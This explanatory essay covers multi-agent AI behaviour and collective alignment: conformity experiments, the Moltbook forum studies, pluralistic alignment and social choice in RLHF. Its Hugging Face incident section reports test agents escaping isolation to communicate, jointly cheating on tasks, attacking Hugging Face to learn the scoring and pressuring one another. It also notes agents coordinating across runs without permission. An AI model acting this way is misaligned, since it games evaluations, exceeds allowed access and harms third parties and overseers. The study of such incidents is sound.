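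Duplicate titles do no harm, but the same tendency can overload anything that agents share. In another experiment, Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity, and gave them no other way to coordinate. Each agent repeated its requests up to 30 times a second to get its own jobs through. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. When people see a crowded queue, some usually wait or go elsewhere because people differ, but copies of one model are more likely to all do the same thing. Similarity also makes it easier for sellers' agents to match one another's prices.

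*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2026) studied the problem with a guessing game. Ten agents each guess a number, and their guesses must add up to a hidden target. They can't see one another's guesses and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Suppose the target is 55. If every agent guesses 5, the total is 50, and if they all then switch to 6, it is 60. They can alternate between the two forever, although five agents guessing 5 and five guessing 6 would reach the target.

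Riedl ran 600 games under three conditions. When he gave the agents different personas and told them to consider what the others might do, they settled into distinct and lasting roles, but these groups did not win noticeably more often than the other groups. He found that performance improved when agents had a shared aim as well as different roles.

Anthropic expects agents in everyday use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and often run on different models. But it still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation. One reason to expect this is that, in De Marzo and colleagues' data, most pairs of models were biased in broadly the same directions, even when they came from different developers, though models from the same family agreed more. Buying agents from several companies may therefore give a customer less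 variety than expected.

In Anthropic's game-building experiments, agents on two older models often proposed conflicting changes to the same files and then abandoned them. Among the newer models, agents on Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 both shared files and completed most of their changes.

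### Trusting other agents too much or too little

An agent that ignored its peers would be useless in most groups, because other agents often know things it doesn't. Anthropic tested whether agents can tell which peers to believe. In one test, an agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using only reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so the lies would eventually contradict the other reports. Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, chose well about 85 per cent of the time even when that rate was higher, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent.

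A second test, which psychologists call a hidden profile, required agents to listen to someone who disagreed with the group. Suppose four agents are choosing between two flats for Ana. All four know that the first flat is cheaper and closer to the station. Each also knows of one serious fault in it, such as damp or a noisy neighbour, that the others haven't heard about. If they discuss only what they all know, they will choose the first flat, even though their combined information clearly favours the second.

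Anthropic ran 400 such discussions per model, on decisions such as hiring, investment and buying property. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time. Groups using the other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. The groups failed because their members did not share or act on what they knew. When one agent had all the facts and decided alone, it was right almost every time.

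The hidden-profile test fills a gap left by De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, because a group that agrees on the wrong flat has made a mistake by any standard, not only by its model's own leanings. The test also shows why general suspicion is a poor remedy. An agent that doubts every report will catch the lying scout, but it will also dismiss the one colleague who has noticed the damp. Anthropic points out that people don't solve this by judgement alone. They also rely on reputations and on courts that discount testimony from people with an interest in the result, but agents have few equivalents so far.

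### Moltbook

In early 2026, Moltbook gave researchers a chance to study AI agents outside the laboratory. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) describes it as a forum similar to Reddit but designed primarily for AI agents, which can post and comment through software. Meta acquired Moltbook in March 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

Studies of Moltbook disagree about whether its agents influenced one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) concludes that they interacted without influencing one another. An agent's topics seemed to depend on its model or its first instructions, and the agent did not adapt to feedback or to the agents it talked with. No agent kept a leading position for long.

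*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found further signs of influence. Agents posted more after other users voted for their posts, and their posts then moved away from their declared personas. They adopted the customs of each community and objected when others broke them. Hostile posts early in a discussion made later replies more hostile, although agents in a dispute usually stopped replying and rarely escalated it.

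The two studies may conflict partly because they measured different things. An agent could post more often after praise and still write about the same things. But their findings also conflict on whether feedback changed the content of posts, and different measures don't obviously explain that. Neither study could compare an agent's answers after showing it different majorities, as De Marzo and colleagues did.

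It is also unclear whose behaviour these studies recorded. An agent on Moltbook may act on its own, or its owner may tell it what to post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour. It cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence about influence in either direction.

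### The Hugging Face incident

There are much more detailed records of the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, using about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

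Many of the test's tasks had no legitimate solution, and the agents on the board worked together on ways to cheat. Most attacked Hugging Face to try to learn how the test was scored. They often wrote that this was outside their task, and a few worried that it was unethical, but this rarely stopped them. Of 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in.

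The records contain clear cases of agents changing what other agents did. Some persuaded others to risk failing their own tasks in experiments that would benefit the rest. One agent that tried to delay such an experiment came under pressure to keep its promise, and its reasoning suggests that it gave in. Agents also restrained one another. One considered emailing a stranger to ask for access to data and asked the board for consent. Another objected that this would be manipulation, so the first dropped the idea.

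Conventions also spread between agents. When the board became crowded, one agent set up a mailbox for messages addressed to it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent seems to have had the same idea independently, as one would expect from copies of the same model. Other agents then took up the practice, and at least one later agent wrote that it was adopting the new convention. METR could attribute the second mailbox to similarity and the later adoption to influence only because it had the agents' reasoning.

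It is much harder to say how far peer influence caused the attack itself. METR had an AI system classify the reason or reasons that each of 100 agents gave when it joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scoring, and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. METR did not check these labels in detail, and an agent may be influenced by something it doesn't write down. But the figures are not evidence that most agents joined simply because others had.

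The timing is also ambiguous, because participation rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one agent showed that a way into Hugging Face worked. Conformity may explain the rise, but the agents had also just learned that one of their goals was achievable. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, a peer's opinion gave no useful information, so only conformity could explain the change. On the message board, peers offered working tools as well as an example.

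The agents on the board were also not a random sample. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed came from 198 tasks that no model had solved. Agents with impossible tasks had more reason to look for ways to cheat, and Anderson argues that agents already inclined to cheat may have been easier to influence. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a single internal OpenAI model, so many may have reached the same conclusion separately.

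The subagent training that OpenAI partly blames may also have contributed, although OpenAI says it let models delegate work to one another in only some cases. Investigating the causes in training was outside METR's remit. A direct test would give the same model the same impossible tasks with and without messages from peers, but METR could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

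Evidence from elsewhere doesn't settle the question. Anderson cites Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), who studied how misaligned ideas spread between agents and found that the risk is currently easy to reduce, but he suspects researchers may struggle to imitate the ideas that would spread in a real group. He also describes tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs without permission. OpenAI's explanation would look incomplete if Anthropic had not trained its models to work as subagents. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably does train them that way, but this is unconfirmed.

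## Whose values should AI follow when people disagree?

Collective alignment requires somebody to choose a standard. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, calls this choice the normative part of alignment. The technical part is getting a system to meet the standard. He lists instructions, intentions, two kinds of preferences, interests and values as possible targets for alignment. If Ana tells her agent, "Get me the cheapest flat near the station," each target leads to a different choice.

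| Target | What the agent tries to follow | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What Ana literally said | Takes a flat with no heating, because it is the cheapest |
| Expressed intentions | What she meant | Takes the cheapest flat that is fit to live in |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | Takes a dearer flat with a balcony, because she keeps clicking on balconies |
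| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Takes a flat on a quieter street, because she doesn't know that freight trains run all night |
| Interests | What is objectively best for her | Takes a flat further out, because the air near the station is bad for her asthma, a risk she knows about and would accept |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as Ana or her society defines this | Refuses to outbid a homeless family for a flat that the landlord has promised them |

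Gabriel finds problems with all of these. Ana's intentions may be harmful or rest on a mistake. Her behaviour is ambiguous because many goals could explain the same clicks. She may want a balcony or just like looking at them. People also adapt to hardship, so a tenant who has only known damp flats may never search for a dry one. Better information won't help if someone wants to hurt a neighbour. And the agent can't determine from Ana's interests whether she or the homeless family should have the flat.

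Gabriel prefers values because they can combine the other targets. For example, an agent could follow Ana's directions within limits that protect other people. But this leaves open which values to use and who chooses them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly asks whether developers should consider only the user or other people as well.

There are four main answers. AI could satisfy people's combined preferences, follow principles that come from a fair process, or follow the norms of each community and role. The fourth answer is that developers could give AI a richer picture of people's values while others reform the institutions around it.

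### Adding up preferences

The most direct answer is to find out what everyone prefers and do whatever best satisfies those preferences overall. This doesn't require settling which moral theory is true, and economists already have methods for inferring preferences from behaviour. RLHF resembles this approach, but using it doesn't settle whose preferences should count. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) point out in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that RLHF is only a technique. A developer could take the ratings from the public or from a panel of ethicists.

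Large groups may also judge more accurately than individuals. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 98 per cent of the time. However, Steingrüber and Baum note that real voters rarely meet these conditions, and that the theorem could also apply to a panel of experts. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, and people disagree about whether there is one.

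A more serious problem is that some preferences may not deserve to count. Suppose 90 residents would each pay $20 to keep newcomers out of their town, and ten newcomers would each pay $150 to get in. The residents would pay $1,800 in total and the newcomers $1,500, so a system that maximises the total keeps the newcomers out. Preference data can also be manipulated. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) warns that a wealthy outsider could bribe the raters, and that it is very hard to trace how any one comparison affected a model's answers.

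A defender can reply that preferences need correcting before they are added up. Developers could leave out spiteful preferences or give more weight to those of people who are worse off. If the newcomers' preferences counted one and a half times as much, their total would be $2,250 and they would get in. Such corrections can improve the result, but each depends on a moral judgement that doesn't come from the preferences. Somebody must also choose the rule for combining preferences, and no rule meets every reasonable requirement.

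Coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, takes this kind of correction much further. A very advanced AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had matured together, then act on those wishes where they agreed. The proposal avoids making today's moral mistakes permanent and limits the influence of whoever programs the system. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that somebody still has to decide whose wishes to extrapolate, and that a process based only on humans might treat animals badly. The residents of a town would also find it hard to check a claim about what wiser versions of themselves would want.

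### Principles from a fair process

Gabriel looks for principles that people with different values could each accept for their own reasons. The philosopher John Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. Gabriel thinks the search for the correct moral theory is the wrong task, because even someone who found it could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and reason. Building that theory into powerful AI would then mean imposing it on people who disagree.

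Gabriel and Keeling (2025) develop this idea into an account of alignment in *A Matter of Principle?*. They argue that aligning AI with human intentions, or training it to be helpful, honest and harmless, gives too little guidance when several parties are involved and fails to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects. They think AI should instead be aligned with whatever principles a fair process produces. Großmann cites *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, for the argument that preferences only partly represent human values.

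Gabriel describes three possible ways to choose principles for AI. One looks for principles that most societies already support, such as human rights. Another uses Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. A resident of the town, for example, would not know whether she was a landlord, a tenant with savings or a newcomer with none. Gabriel expects people behind the veil to choose safety, probably some human control, and perhaps a rule that AI must benefit the worst off. The third combines people's views fairly, for example through voting and discussion. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* adds that the public can examine principles more easily than large datasets of individual choices.

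People may agree on a principle and still disagree about what it requires. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 sets of AI guidelines. The guidelines converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed substantially over what these meant. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles rarely settle particular cases, citing findings that in a substantial share of the comparisons used to train models, the principles conflict or don't favour either answer. For example, the principle "allocate flats fairly" could favour the family that has waited longest or the family in greatest need. If nobody has decided which should take priority, the system will in effect choose, and people may only discover its choice by examining what it does in use.

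A defender of the fair process can extend it to cover how principles are interpreted, much as courts decide what laws mean. Gabriel already requires principles that give detailed guidance and that people still endorse after seeing them in practice. But Steingrüber and Baum warn that people who disagree deeply may agree only on a "lowest common normative denominator". If designers add rules to make the principles useful, they may be imposing values again.

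### Does a fair process only move the disagreement?

Großmann finds Gabriel and Keeling's proposal more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that it moves the problem to defining a fair process. Steingrüber and Baum call a similar difficulty the "bootstrapping problem". A free and equal vote can't justify its result unless the vote itself is justified, and it rests on moral assumptions that some of the people affected may reasonably reject.

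The town would face this problem before anyone voted. Residents would have to decide whether people waiting to move there could take part, and whether a homeless family should have more say than someone looking for a second home. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* uses the philosopher John Broome's theory to argue that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Someone who accepts this could object to the equal weighting that a believer in political equality might insist on.

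The objection shows that no process is morally neutral. Gabriel openly starts from the conviction that people are free and equal, and his account has little to offer someone who rejects it. But people may disagree less about procedures than about outcomes. Residents who can't agree on who should get a flat may still agree that landlords shouldn't write the rules alone, or that people should be able to appeal. The objection would defeat the proposal only if people were as divided about these procedures as about who should get the flats.

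The other answers have the same problem. Adding up preferences requires a rule for adding them, and following local norms requires a way to decide who belongs to the community. Leaving the choice to experts requires a way to choose them. Steingrüber and Baum think supporters of democratic approaches must answer the bootstrapping problem, though they don't consider it decisive.

They also discuss how experts might justify a choice without claiming to know the moral truth. One method is to score each option under several moral theories, multiply each score by one's confidence in the theory, and add the results. Suppose one theory scores allocation by need at 4 and allocation by waiting time at 8, while a second scores them at 10 and 3. An expert with 60 per cent confidence in the first theory and 40 per cent in the second gets 6.4 for need and 6.0 for waiting time. An expert with 80 per cent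 confidence in the first theory and 20 per cent in the second gets 5.2 and 7.0, so the ranking reverses. Gabriel doubts that such methods solve the problem because people with different degrees of confidence have no reason to accept one another's results.

Another option is to reduce how much people need to agree. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. They argue that nobody has forced the assistant's values on its user if she can easily switch to another one, but somebody may have if everyone has to use that assistant to shop. So they recommend preventing monopolies and making differently aligned systems available. This protects users better than it protects anyone else. The homeless family can replace their own agent, but that won't stop Ana's agent from outbidding them.

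### The norms of each community and role

Leibo and colleagues (2025) compare social progress to a patchwork quilt. They argue that people can live together without first agreeing on values, and that AI should follow the norms of the community and role in which it acts, which doesn't require a complete theory of justice. An agent that represents a tenant may bargain hard for her, as a human agent would, while one that works for a housing office should treat applicants impartially.

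Trivedi and colleagues, who include Leibo, make a related argument. They would ask which arrangements can last when people, institutions and AI systems all adapt to one another, rather than what humans want. An arrangement can coordinate people only while they accept it as legitimate. Otherwise, they resist it, work around it or leave.

A stable local custom can be unjust. If a town has long refused to rent flats to a minority, an agent that followed local norms would do the same. Gabriel cites this kind of oppression as one reason the standards of a single society are not enough. He adds that groups with decent but different moralities often come into conflict, and that it may be hard to divide a global technology into local versions.

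One reply is to limit what communities may decide. SCAI's *Values & Norms To Align AI*, a paper from a Singapore conference on AI, proposes three layers. The whole world would agree on a few minimum norms, as it does with basic human rights. Countries or regional bodies such as the European Union would add more demanding ones, and individuals, groups and companies would decide the rest. In the town, a global or national rule could ban discrimination while residents chose between need and waiting time. This reply is reasonable, but it gives up part of the original position, because communities that leave many disagreements unsettled still have to agree on the minimum, and probably on a fair process for reaching it.

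### Richer values and better institutions

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman et al., 2025) calls for richer models of human values and for aligning institutions along with AI. The case for richer models is that a choice doesn't reveal the reasons behind it. If Ana turns down a fifth-floor flat, her AI agent may infer that she dislikes heights. If it knew that she wanted her elderly mother to be able to visit, it could look for buildings with a lift. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* finds written principles unsatisfactory too, because they are usually vague and open to many interpretations.

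*Whose Alignment?* (2026) provides some evidence that judging models only by their final answers can be misleading. It compared how closely language models followed organisations' own ways of making decisions. In one field, models that scored very differently on this measure were about equally accurate in their final answers. Two systems might therefore agree with a housing office on most past applications even though one considers need and the other mainly age. The difference might only become clear when a young family in great need applied.

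The argument for changing institutions is that AI systems can each be aligned and still do harm as a group. Trivedi and colleagues cite Edelman and colleagues for this point. For example, a town rule could stop Ana's agent from holding several flats, while a better model of her reasons would not.

A sceptic can object that this makes a hard problem larger. People may not know their own reasons, and whoever builds the model has to decide which of those reasons count as real values. It is also hard to check whether a system uses them, because a language model's stated reasoning can differ from what produces its answer. A defender can reply that developers can test this by changing one fact at a time, such as whether the applicant has children, and seeing whether the decision changes. Institutional reform also does not have to wait for a complete model of human values, since a town can limit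 holds without knowing why each resident wants a flat. But residents still have to agree on the reform, so this position also needs a way to settle disagreements.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI to serve people whose values differ, without assuming one shared set. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to do this. The earlier question of who should get a scarce flat helps to compare them. In the town, 50 per cent of residents favoured the highest bidder, 30 per cent the household that had waited longest and 20 per cent the household in greatest need.

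*Overton pluralism* means presenting all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. Designers can also exclude answers for other reasons, such as safety. Here the model would explain all three rules and the reasons for each, but would leave out a rule that favoured the mayor's relatives. A list can make a fringe view look as well supported as a common one, so the model could also state how much support each answer has.

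*Steerable pluralism* means answering faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies. The model would argue from need if a homelessness charity asked it to, and just as consistently for the highest bidder if a landlords' association asked for that. Developers have to decide which perspectives to allow. There is also a risk that a broad label, such as "tenant", may lead the model to produce a stereotype.

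*Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would. If someone asked the model the question 1,000 separate times and required a single answer each time, it would choose the highest bidder about 500 times, the longest wait about 300 times and the greatest need about 200 times. One way to measure how far a model is from this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

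D = Σ *p*(*y*) ln[*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)],

where *p*(*y*) is the share of people who give answer *y* and *q*(*y*) is the probability that the model gives it. The divergence is 0 when the two match exactly. If the model chose the highest bidder 90 per cent of the time and each of the other rules 5 per cent of the time, it would be about 0.52.

Sorensen and colleagues recommend comparing whole distributions because averages can hide disagreement. If half of a town's residents rate a policy 1 out of 5 and the other half rate it 5, the average is 3, the same as if everyone had rated it 3. Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey, but a model that follows it also repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them. It is also unclear whose opinions a chatbot used around the world should match.

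In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues reported early evidence that standard alignment training might make models less distributionally pluralistic. Researchers have since worked on training models directly for pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes reward models fitted to particular users or groups, which make a model easier to steer. An earlier method for Overton pluralism used several models to contribute perspectives and another to combine them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses RLHF to train a single small model to present the range of perspectives on its own.

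### When the system has to act

A model can describe three rules for allocating a flat, but a housing system can give the flat to only one household. An Overton-pluralistic system could only list the rules and let a person decide. A steerable system could allocate the flat. But while the charity can ask a chatbot to answer from the charity's perspective without taking a flat away from anyone, whoever steered the housing system would also be deciding for the families.

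A distributionally pluralistic system could choose a rule at random, with a 50 per cent chance of using the highest bid. This would reflect public opinion, but it might not treat the applicants fairly. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* also supports some randomness in algorithmic decisions, but because people's claims differ in strength. If one household's claim were three times as strong as another's, a weighted lottery could give that household a 75 per cent chance of the flat, regardless of how many residents favoured allocation by need. If the town had 100 flats to allocate, it could avoid a lottery between rules by assigning 50 by bid, 30 by waiting time and 20 by need. But a quota of this kind is a political compromise that somebody with the authority to do so would have to make.

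Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) argue in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* that pluralistic alignment has to cover the whole process by which an agent acts. Agents use tools and delegate work over many steps, so the values of whoever designs the process can affect the result well before the final decision. Ratto and colleagues propose that agents represent roles, such as a housing officer or a tenants' advocate, instead of a list of opinions. Each role would have duties, limits on its authority, permitted kinds of evidence and conditions for calling in a person. The system would record which roles it used and how it settled conflicts between them, so that people could challenge its decisions. Ratto and colleagues leave building and testing this design to future work.

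Training would have to change as well. SCAI points out that when people rate a chatbot's answers, they judge the same behaviour that the training is meant to shape. Developers training an agent need to shape its actions in the world, so SCAI considers ratings of text unlikely to work well. Automatic checks on an agent's results don't solve this problem either. A program can confirm that an agent has signed a lease, but it can't determine whether another family should have had the flat unless somebody has already decided which rule applies.

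## How can many people's preferences be combined?

Social choice is the theory of combining many people's preferences into one decision. Economists developed much of it to study elections, but it also applies when a developer trains a model on ratings from people who disagree. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a voting rule because it uses the raters' choices to rank answers.

### The vote inside RLHF

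Suppose the town's housing office wants a chatbot to recommend a rule for allocating flats. The office asks residents to compare three answers. A recommends allocating by waiting time alone, B by a points system that counts both waiting time and need, and C by need alone. Sixty per cent of residents rank A over B over C, and 40 per cent rank B over C over A. Residents compare every pair equally often. The table gives the share of comparisons that each answer wins.

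| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| **B** | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| **C** | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A beats each of the others by 60 per cent to 40, but B has the highest total. Ranking options by these totals gives the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. Under the Borda count with three options, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. For every 100 residents, A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40.

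The reward model in RLHF also puts B first. It normally uses the formula introduced earlier for the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another, which is called the Bradley–Terry model. The developer looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. At the best fit, every answer *i* satisfies

Σ *p*(*i*, *j*) = Σ 1 / (1 + e^−(*r_i* − *r_j*)),

where the sums run over all the other answers *j*, *p*(*i*, *j*) is the share of raters who chose *i* over *j*, and *r* is an answer's score. The left side is the answer's total from the table. The right side is the total that the model predicts. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every rival, so it also has a higher predicted total. Since predicted and actual totals are equal, the scores must put the answers in the same order as the Borda count.

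Here the best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. They reproduce the three totals exactly, but they imply that only 42 per cent of raters prefer A to B, when 60 per cent do. No set of scores with one score per option could reproduce all three votes.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the general result in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They assumed unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a small penalty on large scores, and a model that could give any answer any score. Developers rarely meet all these conditions, and the result can change when they don't. For example, if the housing office never asked anyone to compare B with C, the same residents' choices would give A the highest score.

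### Is B a mistake or a fair compromise?

The case for A is that most residents rank it first. B wins only because C is on the list. If the office dropped C, which nobody prefers to B, A would win by 60 per cent to 40. Whoever chooses which answers to compare can therefore change the winner even if residents' preferences stay the same.

The case for B is that nobody ranks it last, while 40 per cent of residents rank A last. Whether B makes people better off overall depends on how strong their preferences are. Suppose the minority value B at 10 and A at 0, and the majority value A at 10 and B at 7. B is worth 8.2 on average and A is worth 6. If the majority valued B at 2, its average would drop to 5.2 and A would be better. Residents rank the options the same way in both cases, so they would also give the same answers when asked to compare them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no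 method can always work out from comparisons alone which option has the highest average value.

A hypothetical chatbot that advises students on applying to college illustrates the danger. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Training on users' ratings makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which slightly improves the service for most users but badly harms the few who need the money.

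B is a defensible choice for a housing office that wants a rule most people can accept. But RLHF selects B because of which answers the office listed and how often raters saw each pair, not because B is a compromise. With a different list, RLHF could have favoured an answer that a minority hates.

Raters can also exploit the rule. If half of the majority, or 30 per cent of all residents, falsely ranked C above B, B's total would fall to 1.1 and A would win with 1.2.

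### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Two theorems show that a cleverer voting rule can't remove all of these problems. The economist Kenneth Arrow published the first in 1951. It concerns rules that turn any combination of people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. It seems reasonable to require that if everybody prefers one option to another, the group's ranking does too, and that the group's order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that the only rules that meet both requirements are dictatorships, in which the group's ranking always follows one person's.

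A reward model that learns from rankings must therefore fail at least one of the requirements. In the housing example it fails the second, because the order of A and B depends on C. But the theorem doesn't imply that every rule is equally bad, or that the requirements will conflict for the people a developer asks. If residents disagree only about how high a rent cap should be, and each likes a cap less the further it is from their favourite, majority votes always produce a consistent ranking. The theorem assumes that the rule doesn't use information about how strongly people feel, and that everyone has to share one ranking. A developer can avoid these assumptions by measuring strength of preference in a way that can be compared between people, or by giving different people different models.

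Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved the second theorem in the 1970s. They showed that if a rule chooses a single winner without using chance, and at least three options could win, then either one person dictates the result or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. So a developer who pools rankings and always uses the top answer can't ensure that ranking honestly is always in each person's interest. However, misreporting takes some knowledge of how others will vote and a reason to care about the result, and a paid rater may have neither. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that use chance, and language models usually pick their words partly at random.

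### When everyone agrees and the model doesn't

A practical reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen, so it calculates scores from an answer's features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add the results. It proves that the standard training objective and a wide family of similar objectives can violate two requirements. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the model scores that answer higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's preferences on all pairs form a ranking that the model can produce, the model produces it.

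In a simplified version of their example, 60 per cent of raters put a weight of 1 on detail and 3 on friendliness. The other 40 per cent dislike detail and don't care about friendliness, so their weights are −1 and 0.

| Answer | Detail | Friendliness | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| **Q** | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.3 |
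| **R** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **S** | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.0015 |

Everybody prefers S to R. One group prefers it because it is slightly friendlier, and the other because it is slightly less detailed. But the best-fitting weights for the pooled ratings are about 0.2 for detail and 0.1 for friendliness, which put R above S. This mistake adds little to the model's total error because R and S have almost the same features. Changing the weights to correct it would worsen the fit on the much larger differences between the other answers.

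If the developer knew who gave each rating, they could average the two groups' weights to get 0.2 and 1.8, which would rank S above R. Averaging this way always preserves unanimous preferences, but it can't be done from pooled ratings alone.

Ge and colleagues first tried training only on which answer the majority preferred in each pair. This satisfied majority consistency but not Pareto optimality, and they proved that no linear rule that uses only majority preferences can guarantee Pareto optimality. They then designed a rule that satisfies both. The rule counts how many other answers each answer beats in a majority vote. It then considers the answers that a linear model can rank first without contradicting a unanimous preference, and puts the one with the highest count first. It fills the remaining places in the same way. The rule assumes that a linear model can reproduce every rater's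 ranking. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they were not trying to outperform RLHF.

Later work has confirmed the problem and reduced it somewhat. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out a wrong value in Ge and colleagues' proof, but it is easily corrected and the result stands. They also report that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) found the same failures in more flexible reward models. Collecting comparisons evenly across all the ways answers can differ restores Pareto optimality, but not majority consistency. Nasipuri and colleagues' method penalises a linear model for each majority preference it gets wrong. On one set of real ratings, it reduced violations of the two requirements by 16 per cent compared with standard training.

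### How much welfare can a voting rule lose?

The mistake about R and S hardly lowers the raters' welfare, since they barely care which of the two they get. Economists measure how much welfare a rule can lose by its distortion, which is the highest average welfare that any choice could give people, divided by the average welfare that the rule's choice gives them, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always makes a choice with the highest possible average welfare. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) applies this measure to training methods.

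A case with two answers shows where the loss comes from. Suppose 10 per cent of people value A at 1 and B at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and B at 0.03. Raters make more mistakes when they care less. Each chooses their preferred answer with probability 1 / (1 + e^−β*d*), where *d* is the difference in value to them and β measures how consistent they are. If β is 10, the minority choose A almost every time, but the majority choose B only 57 per cent of the time. B still wins about 52 per cent of all comparisons, so the reward model scores B higher. But A is worth 0.1 on average and B only 0.027, so choosing A would have given people 3.7 times as much value on average.

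The rule undervalues A because someone who cares a great deal about it can do no more than choose it every time. With two answers that everyone values between 0 and 1, the ratio can get as close as one likes to

(β/2) / tanh(β/2),

but can't exceed it. This is about 5 when β is 10, and it grows roughly in proportion to β. So the more consistent the raters are, the more welfare the rule can lose, because small preferences then count for nearly as much as large ones. The formula doesn't apply when there are more than two answers.

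### Letting answers compete

In Nash learning from human feedback, the developer trains a model to predict which of any two answers people would prefer, rather than to give each answer a single score (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, 2026). Two versions of the chatbot then compete, each trained to give answers that people prefer to the other's. The goal is a Nash equilibrium. If the developer adds no penalty for drifting from the starting model, a chatbot at this equilibrium wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any rival.

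This helps when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose 40 per cent of residents rank answer A over B over C, 35 per cent rank B over C over A, and 25 per cent rank C over A over B. Then 65 per cent prefer A to B, 75 per cent prefer B to C, and 60 per cent prefer C to A. Whichever answer the chatbot always gives, a majority prefers another. RLHF would settle on B, although 65 per cent of residents prefer A. At the equilibrium, the chatbot gives A half the time, B 20 per cent of the time and C 30 per cent of the time. Each of the three answers wins half its comparisons against this mixture, which social choice theorists call a maximal lottery.

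In the original example, Nash learning would always choose A, because A beats both rivals. Adding or removing C would make no difference. But the 40 per cent who rank A last would always get their last choice, so the method is better at respecting majorities than at finding compromises. When the method mixes answers, two residents who ask the same question may get different advice.

Other methods learn what different groups want and then protect the group that does worst. One of them, MaxMin-RLHF, would choose B in the housing example even if the majority valued it at only 2, because the minority value A at 0. Cai and colleagues find that such methods can be fairer, but that their results depend heavily on how the designer weighs one group's welfare against another's. If there are many groups, a small one with extreme preferences could decide the outcome for everyone.

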